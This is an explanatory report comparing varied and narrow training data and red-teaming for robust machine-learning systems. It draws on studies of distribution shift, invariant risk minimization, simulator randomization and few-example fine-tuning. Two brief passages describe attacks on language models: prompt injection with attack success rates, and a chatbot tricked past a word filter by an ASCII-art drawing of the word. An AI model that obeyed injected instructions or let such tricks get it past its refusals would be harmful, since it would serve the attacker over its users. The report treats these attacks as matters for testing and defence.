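# Varied versus narrow training and red-teaming for robust AI systems

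## What is being compared

A developer who can train a machine-learning system on 100,000 examples, or test it for 1,000 hours, can cover many kinds of situation or concentrate on a few. Laboratories face this choice when they teach a robot to fold clothes, and testers face it when they try to make a chatbot misbehave before its public release. In either case, the situations that matter most are the ones missing from both the training and the tests, because users will create many of them. *Variety* here means how many different sources, tasks, environments or kinds of attack a training or test set spans at a given total size. *Depth* means how much data, computing or repeated effort goes into each.

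Most current systems are trained in more than one stage. Pre-training comes first and teaches a model general patterns from a huge body of text or images. *Fine-tuning* then adapts the model to particular tasks or a particular field by training it further on data from that field. In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts in an environment (a task setting with a reward), and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. *Adversarial training* repeatedly generates inputs that cause errors in the current model and adds them to the training data with the correct answers. These descriptions follow NIST (2025), the American standards institute, whose glossary also covers *red-teaming*, a structured search for flaws in a system, often with an attacker's methods. Red-teaming does not itself change the model, but developers may then train the model against the failures it finds.

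### Distributions, shift and transfer

The *training distribution* is the population of examples or situations from which the training data come. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, write it as a weighted mixture of domains:

P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + qₙPₙ

A domain might be a hospital, a camera or a country. Each subscripted P is the distribution of examples within one domain, and each q is that domain's share of the mixture. *Distribution shift* means that the system is later used on a different mixture. The shift can bring in new domains, as when a tumour detector trained on slides from a few hospitals is used in another one. It can also change only the proportions, so that a group with a small share of the training data becomes the one that matters. *Contextures* (2025), a theory of how models form internal representations, studies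 only changed proportions, arguing that this is enough for foundation models (large pre-trained models that others adapt). That conclusion seems hasty for systems that use software, because they may have to use a tool that did not exist when training ended.

With text, even the boundaries of a distribution are hard to define. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, point out that earlier robustness tests mostly assumed a shift without measuring it. They sorted real messages to OpenAI's chatbots by date, type of user and place. For each of 192 pairs of settings, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on equally large training sets, one from the test setting (say, California) and one from elsewhere (say, Tokyo). A third model judged the answers. The model trained elsewhere lost 73% of the comparisons on average.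 This effect is large, since two interchangeable models would each lose at most about half, but it reflects one judge's preference between fairly small models, not a count of outright failures.

*Robustness* is how well performance holds up under distribution shift or deliberate attack. It is always relative to a particular shift. Koh and colleagues warned that models "cannot be expected to generalize to arbitrary distribution shifts", and cited image classifiers that handled corrupted pictures but not a change of dataset. The size of the shift also matters. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2025 survey, describes language models as fairly tolerant of mild shifts but prone to abrupt drops in performance under severe ones, such as a switch to another language or to dense jargon.

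None of this shows up if the test examples come from the training distribution (*in-distribution* testing). *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a detector of machine-written text on nine of ten subject domains and tested it on the tenth, holding out each domain in turn. The detector fell well short of its in-distribution score every time. Holding out a whole domain is the usual form of *out-of-distribution* testing. Since models that do better on the original data tend to do better on shifted data too, some researchers also report *effective robustness*, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on the original data would predict.

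*Transfer* is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another, and it can be negative. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that use tools, compared a model specialised in web research with the general model it started from. The specialist scored higher than the original on GAIA, a test of general research questions (50.0% against 22.4%), but lower on a test with medical-record tools (17.8% against 38.4%).

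### The average case and the worst case

A test score is normally an average, which can hide differences between parts of the data. In the *WILDS* satellite-image task, a model classified land use correctly in 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa, so someone who plans to use it in Africa needs the lower figure.

An attacker goes further than picking a bad region, and picks the input. Write L(x) for the loss on an input x, a number that grows with how wrong the model's answer is. Ordinary training makes the average of L(x) over the training examples small. Adversarial training makes small the average of

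max L(x + δ), over all permitted changes δ

which is the loss after an opponent has altered each example in the most damaging way the rules allow. For images the rules might permit changes too faint for a person to see.

The aims of good average performance and good worst-case performance conflict. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle and adversarial training as robust but conservative, and proposes a middle course that requires correct answers under most permitted changes rather than all. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that adversarially trained image classifiers were less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary classifiers of matching design, by a mean of 3.5 to 17.5 points. Training for worst-case performance may therefore lower average performance as well as require more computing.

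Language models have no clearly defined set of permitted changes, so testers let an attacker try repeatedly and report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts (or of series of attempts) that produce the unwanted behaviour. The rate for a series depends heavily on how many attempts it contains. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack got through that model's defences 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% each would have succeeded about 38% of the time within ten and 99% within a hundred. The real figures rise more slowly, which suggests that some targets gave way quickly and others held out, a difference that the average rate for a single attempt doesn't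 show.

Defences have improved since. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which give an attack success rate of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. On the same benchmark, the rate for the most robust model from another company was 16.5% within fifteen attempts. The International AI Safety Report (2025) had put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half with ten attempts. These numbers come from different tests, so they do not show a trend, but an attack success rate means little without knowing the number of attempts and something about the attacker.

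### Variety, amount and quality

A developer who goes from one data source to ten has usually also collected more data. If the model improves, the extra examples may be the cause. A fair comparison therefore keeps the total number of examples fixed and changes only how many come from each source.

*EgoVerse* (2026), a collection of first-person video of human tasks for training robots, varied the diversity of its training data while holding the total amount fixed. Its controlled experiments used two tasks, folding clothes and placing a cup on a saucer, with 16 demonstrators and 16 scenes. One experiment used two hours of footage from a single scene, varied how many people appeared in it, and tested on a person absent from the training data. Another used four hours of footage and increased the numbers of scenes and people from four to eight each. When the total is fixed, adding a person leaves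 less footage of the others, and the debate over variety and depth is about this tradeoff.

Data quality can mislead in the same way, because a varied collection may also contain better or worse examples. *SPARQ* (2025) separated quality from diversity by filtering machine-generated practice problems from a single source, keeping the number of training samples fixed. Which filter worked better depended on the test. Filtering for quality alone gave better results on problems like those in training, while filtering for diversity alone did better out of distribution, where it performed about as well as filtering for both.

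The comparison also depends on whether the budget fixes the amount of computing or the number of demonstrations. *MESA* (2026), an evaluation of robot-control models, fixed the computing and added ten demonstrations from each of 736 extra tasks, with no consistent gain in generalisation. The original demonstrations stayed in the training set but presumably got fewer training steps, whereas fixing the number of demonstrations would have forced some of them out. The starting model can matter more than how the budget is set. In the same study, one pre-trained model with ten demonstrations per task consistently beat its predecessor with a hundred.

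Even a careful comparison can leave more than one explanation for its result. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 12,000 tasks while widening the pool of tools from one subject domain to four. Separately, they trained a model on 12,000 to 48,000 web-research tasks with only search and browsing tools. The 12,000 varied tasks gave better out-of-distribution results than the 48,000 narrow ones. The amount of data cannot explain this, since the varied set was a quarter of the size. But the tasks also differed in subject and kind, so the number of tools may not account for all of the improvement.

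Training data can vary in topic (medicine or finance), format (a plain question or a table), task (summarising or calculating) and environment (a web browser or a hospital's record system). Attacks vary by *attack family*, a group of attacks that work in the same general way. A change of format can also be an attack. In an example from NIST, a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word may comply when the attacker draws the word as a picture made of keyboard characters. For tool use, Chen and colleagues list five ways a test can differ from training: the tasks, the pool of tools, the subset of tools on offer, the protocol for calling them, and whether the environment keeps a memory of past actions. A training set can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in the others. The breadth of red-teaming is measured by *coverage*, the share of possible ways to fail that a set of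 tests has a chance of finding.

Counting sources is a crude measure of variety because sources can resemble each other. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) kept the training text at 100,000 words and varied the number of children who contributed to it. Prediction of held-out text improved as the number of children rose, but the main grammar test showed no clear change. The number of children accounted for about 67% of the variation in prediction scores, while a measure of divergence in word frequencies accounted for 93%. The study does not claim that either factor causes the improvement.

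### A worked example

The trade-off already appears in a problem small enough to do by hand. (This is the report's own arithmetic and comes from no source.) Suppose the sources are hospitals, and each has its own true average for some measurement. Those averages differ between hospitals with variance 1. Single readings within a hospital scatter around its average with variance 100. A developer can afford N = 1,000 readings, spreads them evenly over k hospitals, and uses the overall mean as the prediction for a new hospital from the same population. Then

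expected squared error = 1 + 1/k + 100/N

The 1 is error from the new hospital's own peculiarities, which data from other hospitals cannot remove. The 1/k comes from the chance selection of hospitals in the sample. The 100/N is noise in the readings and depends only on their total number. With 1,000 readings in total, the error is 2.1 with one hospital, 1.2 with ten, and 1.11 with a hundred, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first few hospitals. Extra readings are a poor substitute for extra hospitals. Unlimited data from one hospital would leave the error at 2, while 250 readings spread over ten hospitals would bring it to 1.5.

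If the developer knows which hospital will use the system, taking all 1,000 readings there gives an error of 0.1. Pooling readings from ten hospitals, including the right one, gives an error of 1.0, because the other nine pull the estimate towards their own averages. Depth is therefore better than variety when the target is known, and worse when the target is an unknown member of the population.

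Real training differs from this toy problem in at least two ways. First, a neural network can learn to treat sources differently, unlike the overall mean. Even in the toy problem, a developer who averages the overall mean with the known hospital's own mean cuts the pooled error from 1.0 to 0.55, still well above 0.1. A network may do better if the sources share structure that helps with all of them. Second, the new hospital may come from another population. If that population's average lies 2 units away, the error rises by 4 regardless of k, to 6.1 with one hospital and 5.11 with a hundred. Variety still reduces the error by the same 0.99, but it cannot remove most of the error.

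### Three positions

*Variety first* is the view that developers should spread the budget widely, because nobody knows which situation comes next and each new source makes a system less dependent on the quirks of earlier ones. *Depth first* is the view that they should concentrate it, because hard skills and strong defences come from repeated work on the same problems, and spreading that work thinly leaves them all half-developed. *Relevance first* is the view that the number of sources and the effort spent on each matter less than whether the training and test situations resemble, in the respects that decide success, the ones the system will meet.

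## The case for variety

A model trained on a narrow set of data, such as one hospital, one simulator or one level of a game, can score very well in training by relying on peculiarities of that setting. Supporters of variety give three reasons why more settings should help: accidental cues stop working when the setting changes, a wide enough range of settings will include the real one, and no model can memorise a separate solution for every setting in a very large collection. Most of the classic experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used networks that are small by today's standards.

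### Shortcuts that work in only one setting

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) begins with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most of the training photographs show cows on green pasture and camels in the desert, so the classifier can score well by using the background as a *shortcut*, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The argument for variety assumes that the shortcut's reliability changes from one setting to another, that some other cue (here the animal's shape) is equally reliable in all of them, and that training on several settings makes a model prefer the stable cue. Developers make the same assumptions when they train a chatbot to behave well across many kinds of conversation.

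The experiment that tested this used handwritten digits. A model had to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but the researchers flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so shape matched the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured every image red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

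Ordinary training pools the two environments and minimises the average error. Colour gives the right answer about 85% of the time in the pooled data, so it is a better cue than shape. The pooled model scored 87.4% in training but only 17.1% in the test, far worse than guessing, so having two environments did not help it.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) makes use of the difference between the environments. It looks for features on which a single final classifier is the best possible one in every environment at once. Suppose a model relies on colour with 85% confidence. That is too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second. In the pooled data the two errors cancel, so ordinary training has no reason to change anything. The practical version of IRM counts them separately, by minimising the sum over environments e of

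Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²

Φ is the model's output, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the output. The slope is zero when making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce its loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the formula squares the slopes, overconfidence in one environment cannot offset underconfidence in another. Relying on colour therefore incurs a penalty, while relying on shape, which is right 75% of the time in both environments, does not. The IRM model scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, fairly close to a model that saw only greyscale images (73.5% and 73.0%). Giving up the shortcut lowered training accuracy by about 17 points. A developer who looked only at in-distribution scores would have considered this a setback.

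More variety could also have stopped the pooled model from relying on colour. With a third environment of equal size in which colour matched the label 10% of the time, colour would be right in only 60% of the pooled data, and shape would be the better cue. Pooling removes a shortcut only when the shortcut's reliability varies enough between environments, and in the original two it varied too little.

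Another example from the same paper shows how little a mild disagreement can reveal. A cause X₁ produces an outcome Y, and Y produces a consequence X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

Both X₁ and the noise in Y have variance s, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Predicting that Y equals X₁ is the best use of X₁ in every environment, but X₂ is a useful shortcut in training because its own noise is comparatively small. A predictor fitted to equal amounts of data from both environments gives X₂ a weight of 0.94, and its mean squared error is 0.94, compared with 15 for the rule that uses X₁ alone. In a new environment with s = 0.1, the pooled predictor's error is 0.88 and the simple rule's is 0.1. This reversal would have been hard to foresee from the training environments, because the best weights on X₂ there are 0.91 and 0.95, while the best weight in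 the new environment is 0.09.

Settings therefore need to differ, however many there are. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them can't show which cues are stable. Their guarantee for linear models requires more than d − r + d/r suitably different settings, where d is the dimension of the representation and r is the number of independent features it keeps. With d = 100 and r = 10, that means more than 100 settings. They call this pessimistic because two or three were enough in their experiments.

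Later work showed that the method can fail in environments far from the training ones, where a developer would want its protection. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can almost satisfy the penalty, and match the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all of the training data, yet behave like a pooled model in such an environment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had written the IRM paper with two others, then ran a much larger comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image collections, each made up of several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time. When they tuned each method on data from the training domains, plain pooling averaged 67.0% accuracy on the held-out domains and IRM averaged 66.0%. No method beat pooling by more than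 about a point under any of their three tuning procedures.

Even on the coloured digits, IRM's advantage depended on the tuning data. With validation data from the training domains, pooling scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%, averaged over the held-out environments. This is probably because a model that uses colour also scores better on validation data from the two environments where colour is a good cue. IRM did better, by 70.2% to 58.5%, only when the researchers chose its settings with data from the test domain, which isn't available to someone who doesn't yet know that domain.

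This result weakens the case for special algorithms but fits the variety-first position fairly well, since a developer with data from many domains can apparently just pool them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that pooling did well partly because of larger networks and *data augmentation*, which makes random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images and is an easy way to add variety. They also note that in the collections other than the coloured digits, a change of domain alters how the images look but probably not which label belongs to which image. Shortcuts that reverse direction may be rare in such data. Because every method had the same domains to train on, the comparison doesn't show whether spending the same budget on fewer domains with more examples each would have worked as well.

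### Ranges wide enough to include the real world

A robot trained in a simulator faces a distribution shift as soon as it starts real work, because the simulated friction, lighting and camera angles are all slightly wrong. Engineers cannot correct every error, so in *domain randomization* they train the model on many different variations of the simulator. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested the hypothesis that with enough variation in the simulator, a model will work in the real world without further training, because reality will look like one more variation. The method requires the developer to know how the simulator differs from reality, and to choose a range for each difference that includes the real value. A single model must also be able to do well across all the ranges.

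Each of their detectors had to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, they varied the textures, the lights, the camera's position and the number of other objects on the table. The textures were random colours, gradients and checkerboards, with no attempt at realism. On real webcam images, the detectors were accurate to about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot using two of the better detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

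One of their tests compared the effects of variety and amount of training data. With the total fixed at 10,000 training images, accuracy fell markedly when the images used fewer than 1,000 textures. With 1,000 textures, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000, even though the extra images showed objects in new positions.

But variety in one respect did not make up for a lack of it in another. When the researchers left the extra objects out of the training images, the error on real images of an object by itself rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. On real images with other objects present, it rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, no matter how many textures the model had seen. Adding random noise to the training images made no noticeable difference, so a developer who varied the noise instead of the extra objects would still have had a poor detector.

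Choosing the ranges by hand is laborious, and OpenAI automated it for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, started the controller's training in a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the real robot. Every variable quantity had a lower and an upper limit, which at first were equal. The program then repeated these steps:

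1. Pick one quantity at random and set it to one of its two limits.
2. Draw the other quantities at random from their current ranges, run the controller, and record how well it does.
3. After enough runs at that limit, average the results. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the limit back in.

The range of environments therefore grew only as fast as the controller could cope with it. By the end of training on the cube, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is about 9.8), and the cube's mass ranged from 36 to 158 grams.

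The clearest comparison comes from an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. Two controllers trained for the same length of time, one with the automatic ranges and the other with fixed ranges that the team had chosen manually for an earlier project. They did about equally well in simulation, where the first averaged 40.5 successes in a row and the second 42.5, out of a possible 50. On the real hand, the first averaged 13.3 and the second 2.7. The vision model shows the same pattern more strongly. Without randomization, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

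A controller trained with hand-chosen ranges in the earlier project had averaged 18.8 successes on the robot of that time, more than the 13.3 that the automatic ranges achieved with equal training. The same controller averaged only 4.0 after the team changed the hardware and the simulator. So a moderate range carefully matched to one robot can do as well as a wide one, until the robot changes. Wide ranges seem to have replaced months of manual tuning, but the result doesn't prove that they are always better.

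The famous result with the cube also took an enormous amount of training. After two weeks, neither the automatic nor the hand-chosen ranges had produced a controller that could finish half of a standard scramble. The team had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. The best controller trained for months, on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. It completed half the scramble in 60% of trials and all of it in 20% (two trials out of ten), with sensors inside the cube reporting the angles of its faces. A supporter of depth could fairly cite this result too. Simulation allowed both variety and depth because each new environment required only computing time.

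When Akkaya and colleagues trained new controllers with ranges fixed from the start, the controllers with the widest ranges took longest to learn. The researchers suspect that on a hard enough task, a controller that starts with very wide ranges would never succeed often enough to learn.

The premise about choosing the right ranges is the weakest part of the argument, and it becomes harder to satisfy as the number of quantities grows. If each of 100 independent ranges has a 99% chance of including the real value, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%. To deal with this, practitioners usually start by building a simulator close to the real environment and calibrating it, so that the random variation around it will cover reality, according to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021). The training is therefore already quite relevant before any variety is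 added. Engineers can do this for a robot hand because they can measure the real system, but nobody can measure in advance what a chatbot's users will ask.

The real value doesn't always have to be inside the range, though. The hand could still turn the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, or poked it with a toy giraffe, none of which had happened in training. They did not measure how much these changes hurt its performance, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

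### Too many settings to memorise

A player can finish a game with three fixed levels by memorising three sequences of button presses. With a hundred thousand levels, learning to play is easier than memorising. The argument for variety depends on three assumptions: that some general skill works on all the levels, that memorising gets harder with each additional level, and that training will produce the general skill once memorising is harder than learning it.

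As a toy example, suppose that memorising a level takes up one unit of a network's capacity and learning a general way of playing takes up 500. Memorising then takes less capacity for up to 500 levels, so more variety would bring little benefit within that range and a large benefit beyond it. Studies of in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, report a similar threshold in the number of training tasks. Training does not simply select the solution that uses less capacity, and a real network can memorise some levels while learning general rules from others. Still, the example suggests that a larger network, with more room to memorise, may need more levels before it generalises.

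*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games designed around the problem of memorisation. A program generates the levels, varying their layout, their artwork, and where and when objects appear. Within a level, the same actions always have the same result, so a memorised sequence of actions would work perfectly there but be nearly useless in a new level. An agent that relies on memorisation will therefore score much higher on its training levels than on new ones, which makes memorisation easy to detect.

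*Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual procedure as training an agent for 25 million steps on the first 200 levels of a game, then testing it on the game's full range of levels. That is an average of 125,000 steps of practice per level. Spreading the same number of steps over 100,000 levels would leave 250 for each, which is probably too few to perfect a sequence of actions for any of them. When the total number of steps is fixed, adding levels therefore discourages memorisation both by giving the agent more to remember and by reducing its practice on each level.

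The robot hand experiments suggest what a model may learn instead. Akkaya and colleagues hypothesised that a network with limited capacity cannot store a separate solution for each of a vast number of environments, so a controller with memory will learn to identify its environment during use. Their tests in simulation were consistent with this. The controller took about 1.6 seconds longer to flip the cube the first time than on later flips, which settled at about 4 seconds each. When the researchers erased its memory or changed the simulated physics halfway through, it slowed down and then recovered. A second network could tell from the controller's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy, although nobody had trained the controller to record this. The controller also adapted partly to a broken joint, but never regained the performance of an intact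 hand.

The task stays the same in all of this work. Procgen tests an agent on new levels of the game it has practised, so a high score doesn't show how well it would play a different game. The robot hand that adapted to strange physics was still turning the same kind of object. A general skill for one game may have little in common with the skill for another. If so, the argument's first premise fails once the variety extends to different tasks.

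*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) trained robots to copy real human demonstrations, varying both the number of environments and the number of objects in each. With few environments, using several objects in each improved performance. At 16 environments, the gain from using more than one object in each was negligible, even though the study did not hold the amount of data fixed and the robots trained with more objects had more demonstrations to learn from. The paper therefore recommends visiting as many environments as possible and using one new object in each. Generally, 32 such pairs were enough for a robot to handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places.

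Here too, though, only the places and objects varied, and each robot learned a single task. Results were mixed when the tasks varied. *MESA* found no consistent gain. Chen and colleagues found a clear gain, but some of their tests required tools that the narrow training set lacked.

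## The case for depth on a narrow set

When a fixed training budget covers several tasks, each added task leaves less training for the others, and supporters of depth think this loss usually outweighs the benefit. They also argue that a few good examples can bring out abilities a model already has, that hard training on one subject can improve reasoning in general, and that a narrow target is easier to measure and defend.

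### Practice spread too thinly

A saying attributed to Bruce Lee holds that the opponent to fear has practised one kick 10,000 times, not 10,000 kicks once each. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (2026), a mathematical study of practice in general rather than of AI, shows that the saying needs an extra assumption. Suppose a skill improves in proportion to practice until the learner masters it after τ hours, and not at all after that. The value of x hours of practice is then

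f(x) = min(x/τ, 1)

With 10,000 hours and τ = 1,000, a learner can master ten skills or half-learn twenty, and the total value is 10 either way. Hours are wasted only if the learner spends them on a skill already mastered.

Depth is therefore better only if a half-learned skill is worth less than half as much as a mastered one. If the value before mastery were (x/τ)², the twenty half-learned skills would be worth 5 in total, compared with 10 for the ten mastered ones. If it were the square root of x/τ, the twenty would be worth about 14, and spreading the practice would be better.

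Long tasks tend to favour mastery, because an agent that is only fairly good at everything may finish few of them. If errors are independent and any one of them causes the task to fail, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 35% of ten-step tasks. At 99% per step, it will complete about 90%.

Reinforcement learning can also produce almost no improvement if the training budget runs out early, while the model still rarely succeeds. In GRPO, a widely used method for training language models, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers are wrong, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With groups of eight, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces a group with both right and wrong answers only about 8% of the time. At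 a 10% success rate, this rises to 57%.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides some direct evidence that repetition helps. With the number of training updates fixed, fine-tuning on many passes through a small set of long worked solutions gave substantially better results than using a larger set, across all the models, benchmarks and data sources in the study. The models memorised their examples and also generalised better, which weakens the argument that memorising and generalising compete. The paper does not explain why repetition helped, and it gives no rule for choosing the size of the set in advance. It also compares the number of examples rather than their variety, and a small set may cover as many kinds of problem as a large one.

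The developer must also know which skills users will need, because training deeply on a few skills is of little use if users need a different one.

### A few examples can bring out existing abilities

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a pre-trained language model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Developers had assumed that making a useful assistant took many more examples. Human judges compared the model's answers with those of other assistants on 300 test prompts. They generally preferred it to a version of the same model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and rated it at least as good as GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases.

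The proposed explanation is the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small fine-tuning set should be enough. The pre-trained model must already be capable, though, because fine-tuning examples can't bring out knowledge it doesn't have.

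But the 1,000 examples covered a wide range, and only the style of the answers was uniform. Zhou and colleagues drew 400 of them from a network of question-and-answer sites, sampling evenly across subjects from physics to cooking. They added how-to articles from 19 categories, short stories, one example from each of 50 language tasks, and 200 prompts they wrote themselves, aiming for variety.

*LIMA*'s follow-up experiments, on a smaller model, also favour variety. With 2,000 examples from each source, the question-and-answer sites gave significantly better results than the how-to articles, whose prompts all had the same form, though the researchers acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. Filtering for quality added half a point on a six-point scale. Enlarging the training set up to 16-fold with more material from the question-and-answer sites brought no improvement. Depth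 in this debate means something close to adding more examples of the same sort, so *LIMA* is much stronger evidence for small training sets than for narrow ones.

A few well-chosen examples greatly improved a skill that the training set had not covered. The original 1,000 examples were all single-turn, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when the researchers held conversations with it. After they added 30 dialogues and retrained it, it failed in 1 of 46. Zhou and colleagues took this as further evidence that the ability came from pre-training, since 30 dialogues could hardly have taught it from nothing.

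### Training on a single problem

Mathematics is a popular subject for intensive training because a program can check the answers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model receives a reward whenever the program finds its answer correct. Supporters of depth hope this training builds habits, such as working in steps and checking results, that help in other subjects.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single math problem, chosen from a pool of 1,209. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, was small and had already had extensive mathematical training. Every training batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 per step. Over as many as 2,000 steps, that comes to about two million attempts. The researchers point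 out that the method reduces the data needed but not the computation.

Training on the best single problem, from geometry, raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and average accuracy over six mathematical tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on the whole pool gave 73.6% and 35.9%, so one problem worked practically as well as 1,209. Most of the other problems tested individually also raised the MATH500 score by about 30 percentage points or more. The exceptions were mainly problems for which the model almost never produced the listed answer.

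The gains extended beyond geometry. Accuracy rose from 37.1% to 89.5% on algebra and from 24.2% to 83.9% on number theory. On the easier part of ARC, a test of school science questions, it rose from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the full pool lowered it to 42.2%. The model also kept improving on new problems long after it had learned to solve the training problem nearly every time. By the end, its reasoning on that one problem had degenerated into multilingual gibberish with the correct steps mixed in, yet its answers to other problems remained readable and accurate.

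Much of the improvement from training on one problem came from fixing the form of the answers; a single geometry problem is unlikely to have taught the model number theory. Before training, the model often failed to put its final answer in the box that the test required, and about 40% of its answers on MATH500 ended in repetition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded it for filling the box, whether or not the answer was right, its score rose to about 65%. Rewarding correct answers on one algebra problem raised the score to 72.8%, so rewarding the format alone achieved about four-fifths of that gain. The fraction is similar for training on the full pool.

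With a larger model from the same family, most of the gain didn't require training. Putting the algebra problem and a worked answer into the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training on the problem. But the content of the problem mattered. When the researchers cut it down to its hardest step, calculating a cube root, training on that step gave 65.4%, about the same as rewarding the format alone.

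### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large set of problems and tested how much it mattered whether the rewards were correct. Correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the extra ability must have been in the model already.

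The *elicitation* argument is that training of this kind mostly makes a model use abilities it got from pre-training, rather than giving it new ones. The researchers found that one such ability was writing out reasoning as computer code, without running the code. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, it did so in over 90% of its answers.

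That habit cannot account for the whole effect. Even if the model had used code in every answer and been right 60.9% of the time, its score would have risen by only 11.5 points from its initial 49.4%. Better formatting probably explains some of the remainder. Shao and colleagues attribute the amplification to GRPO's limit on how far one update can change the probability of a piece of text. This limit biases training towards whatever the model was already likely to write, even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reaches a somewhat different conclusion, that under random rewards the limit mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

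Whether these methods work depends on the model. Random and wrong rewards nearly always failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which come from different developers than Qwen, and often made them worse. Shao and colleagues found that one-example training often failed on these models too. Wang and colleagues had found that it raised a small Llama model's MATH500 score by 5 points, more than training on the full pool did but far less than it raised Qwen's scores.

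A less favourable explanation is that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs of this in MATH-500 and attributed the gains from bad rewards to recall of memorised problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which reviews the dispute, describes the key experiment, in which correct rewards produced lasting gains on freshly generated arithmetic problems, while random or wrong rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports evidence of the same kind of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B, but weaker signs that training activates the memorised answers.

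Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, agree that contamination is a problem but doubt that it is the main cause. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, and it completed 21% of the problems word for word. It completed none on a test of made-up mathematical operations, yet random rewards raised its score on that test from 27.2% to 53.6%. They conclude that bad rewards work where a model is already capable, whether or not it has seen the test. Correct rewards raised the same score to 82.4%, so the quality of the reward still mattered a great deal.

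Their logic puzzles are a harder test for the depth-first position, because the models were bad at them to begin with. On a set with 35 kinds of puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B started at 1.5%. Training on the full set raised this to 42.6%, while training on one puzzle left it between 0.8% and 2.4%. One of those single puzzles was too hard for the model to solve at first, so the model may have had nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore tried two easier ones. The model soon mastered them and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on any other type. The broad transfer in mathematics therefore depended on what the model could already do. It is unclear how much of the full set's advantage came from variety, because the set also contained more puzzles.

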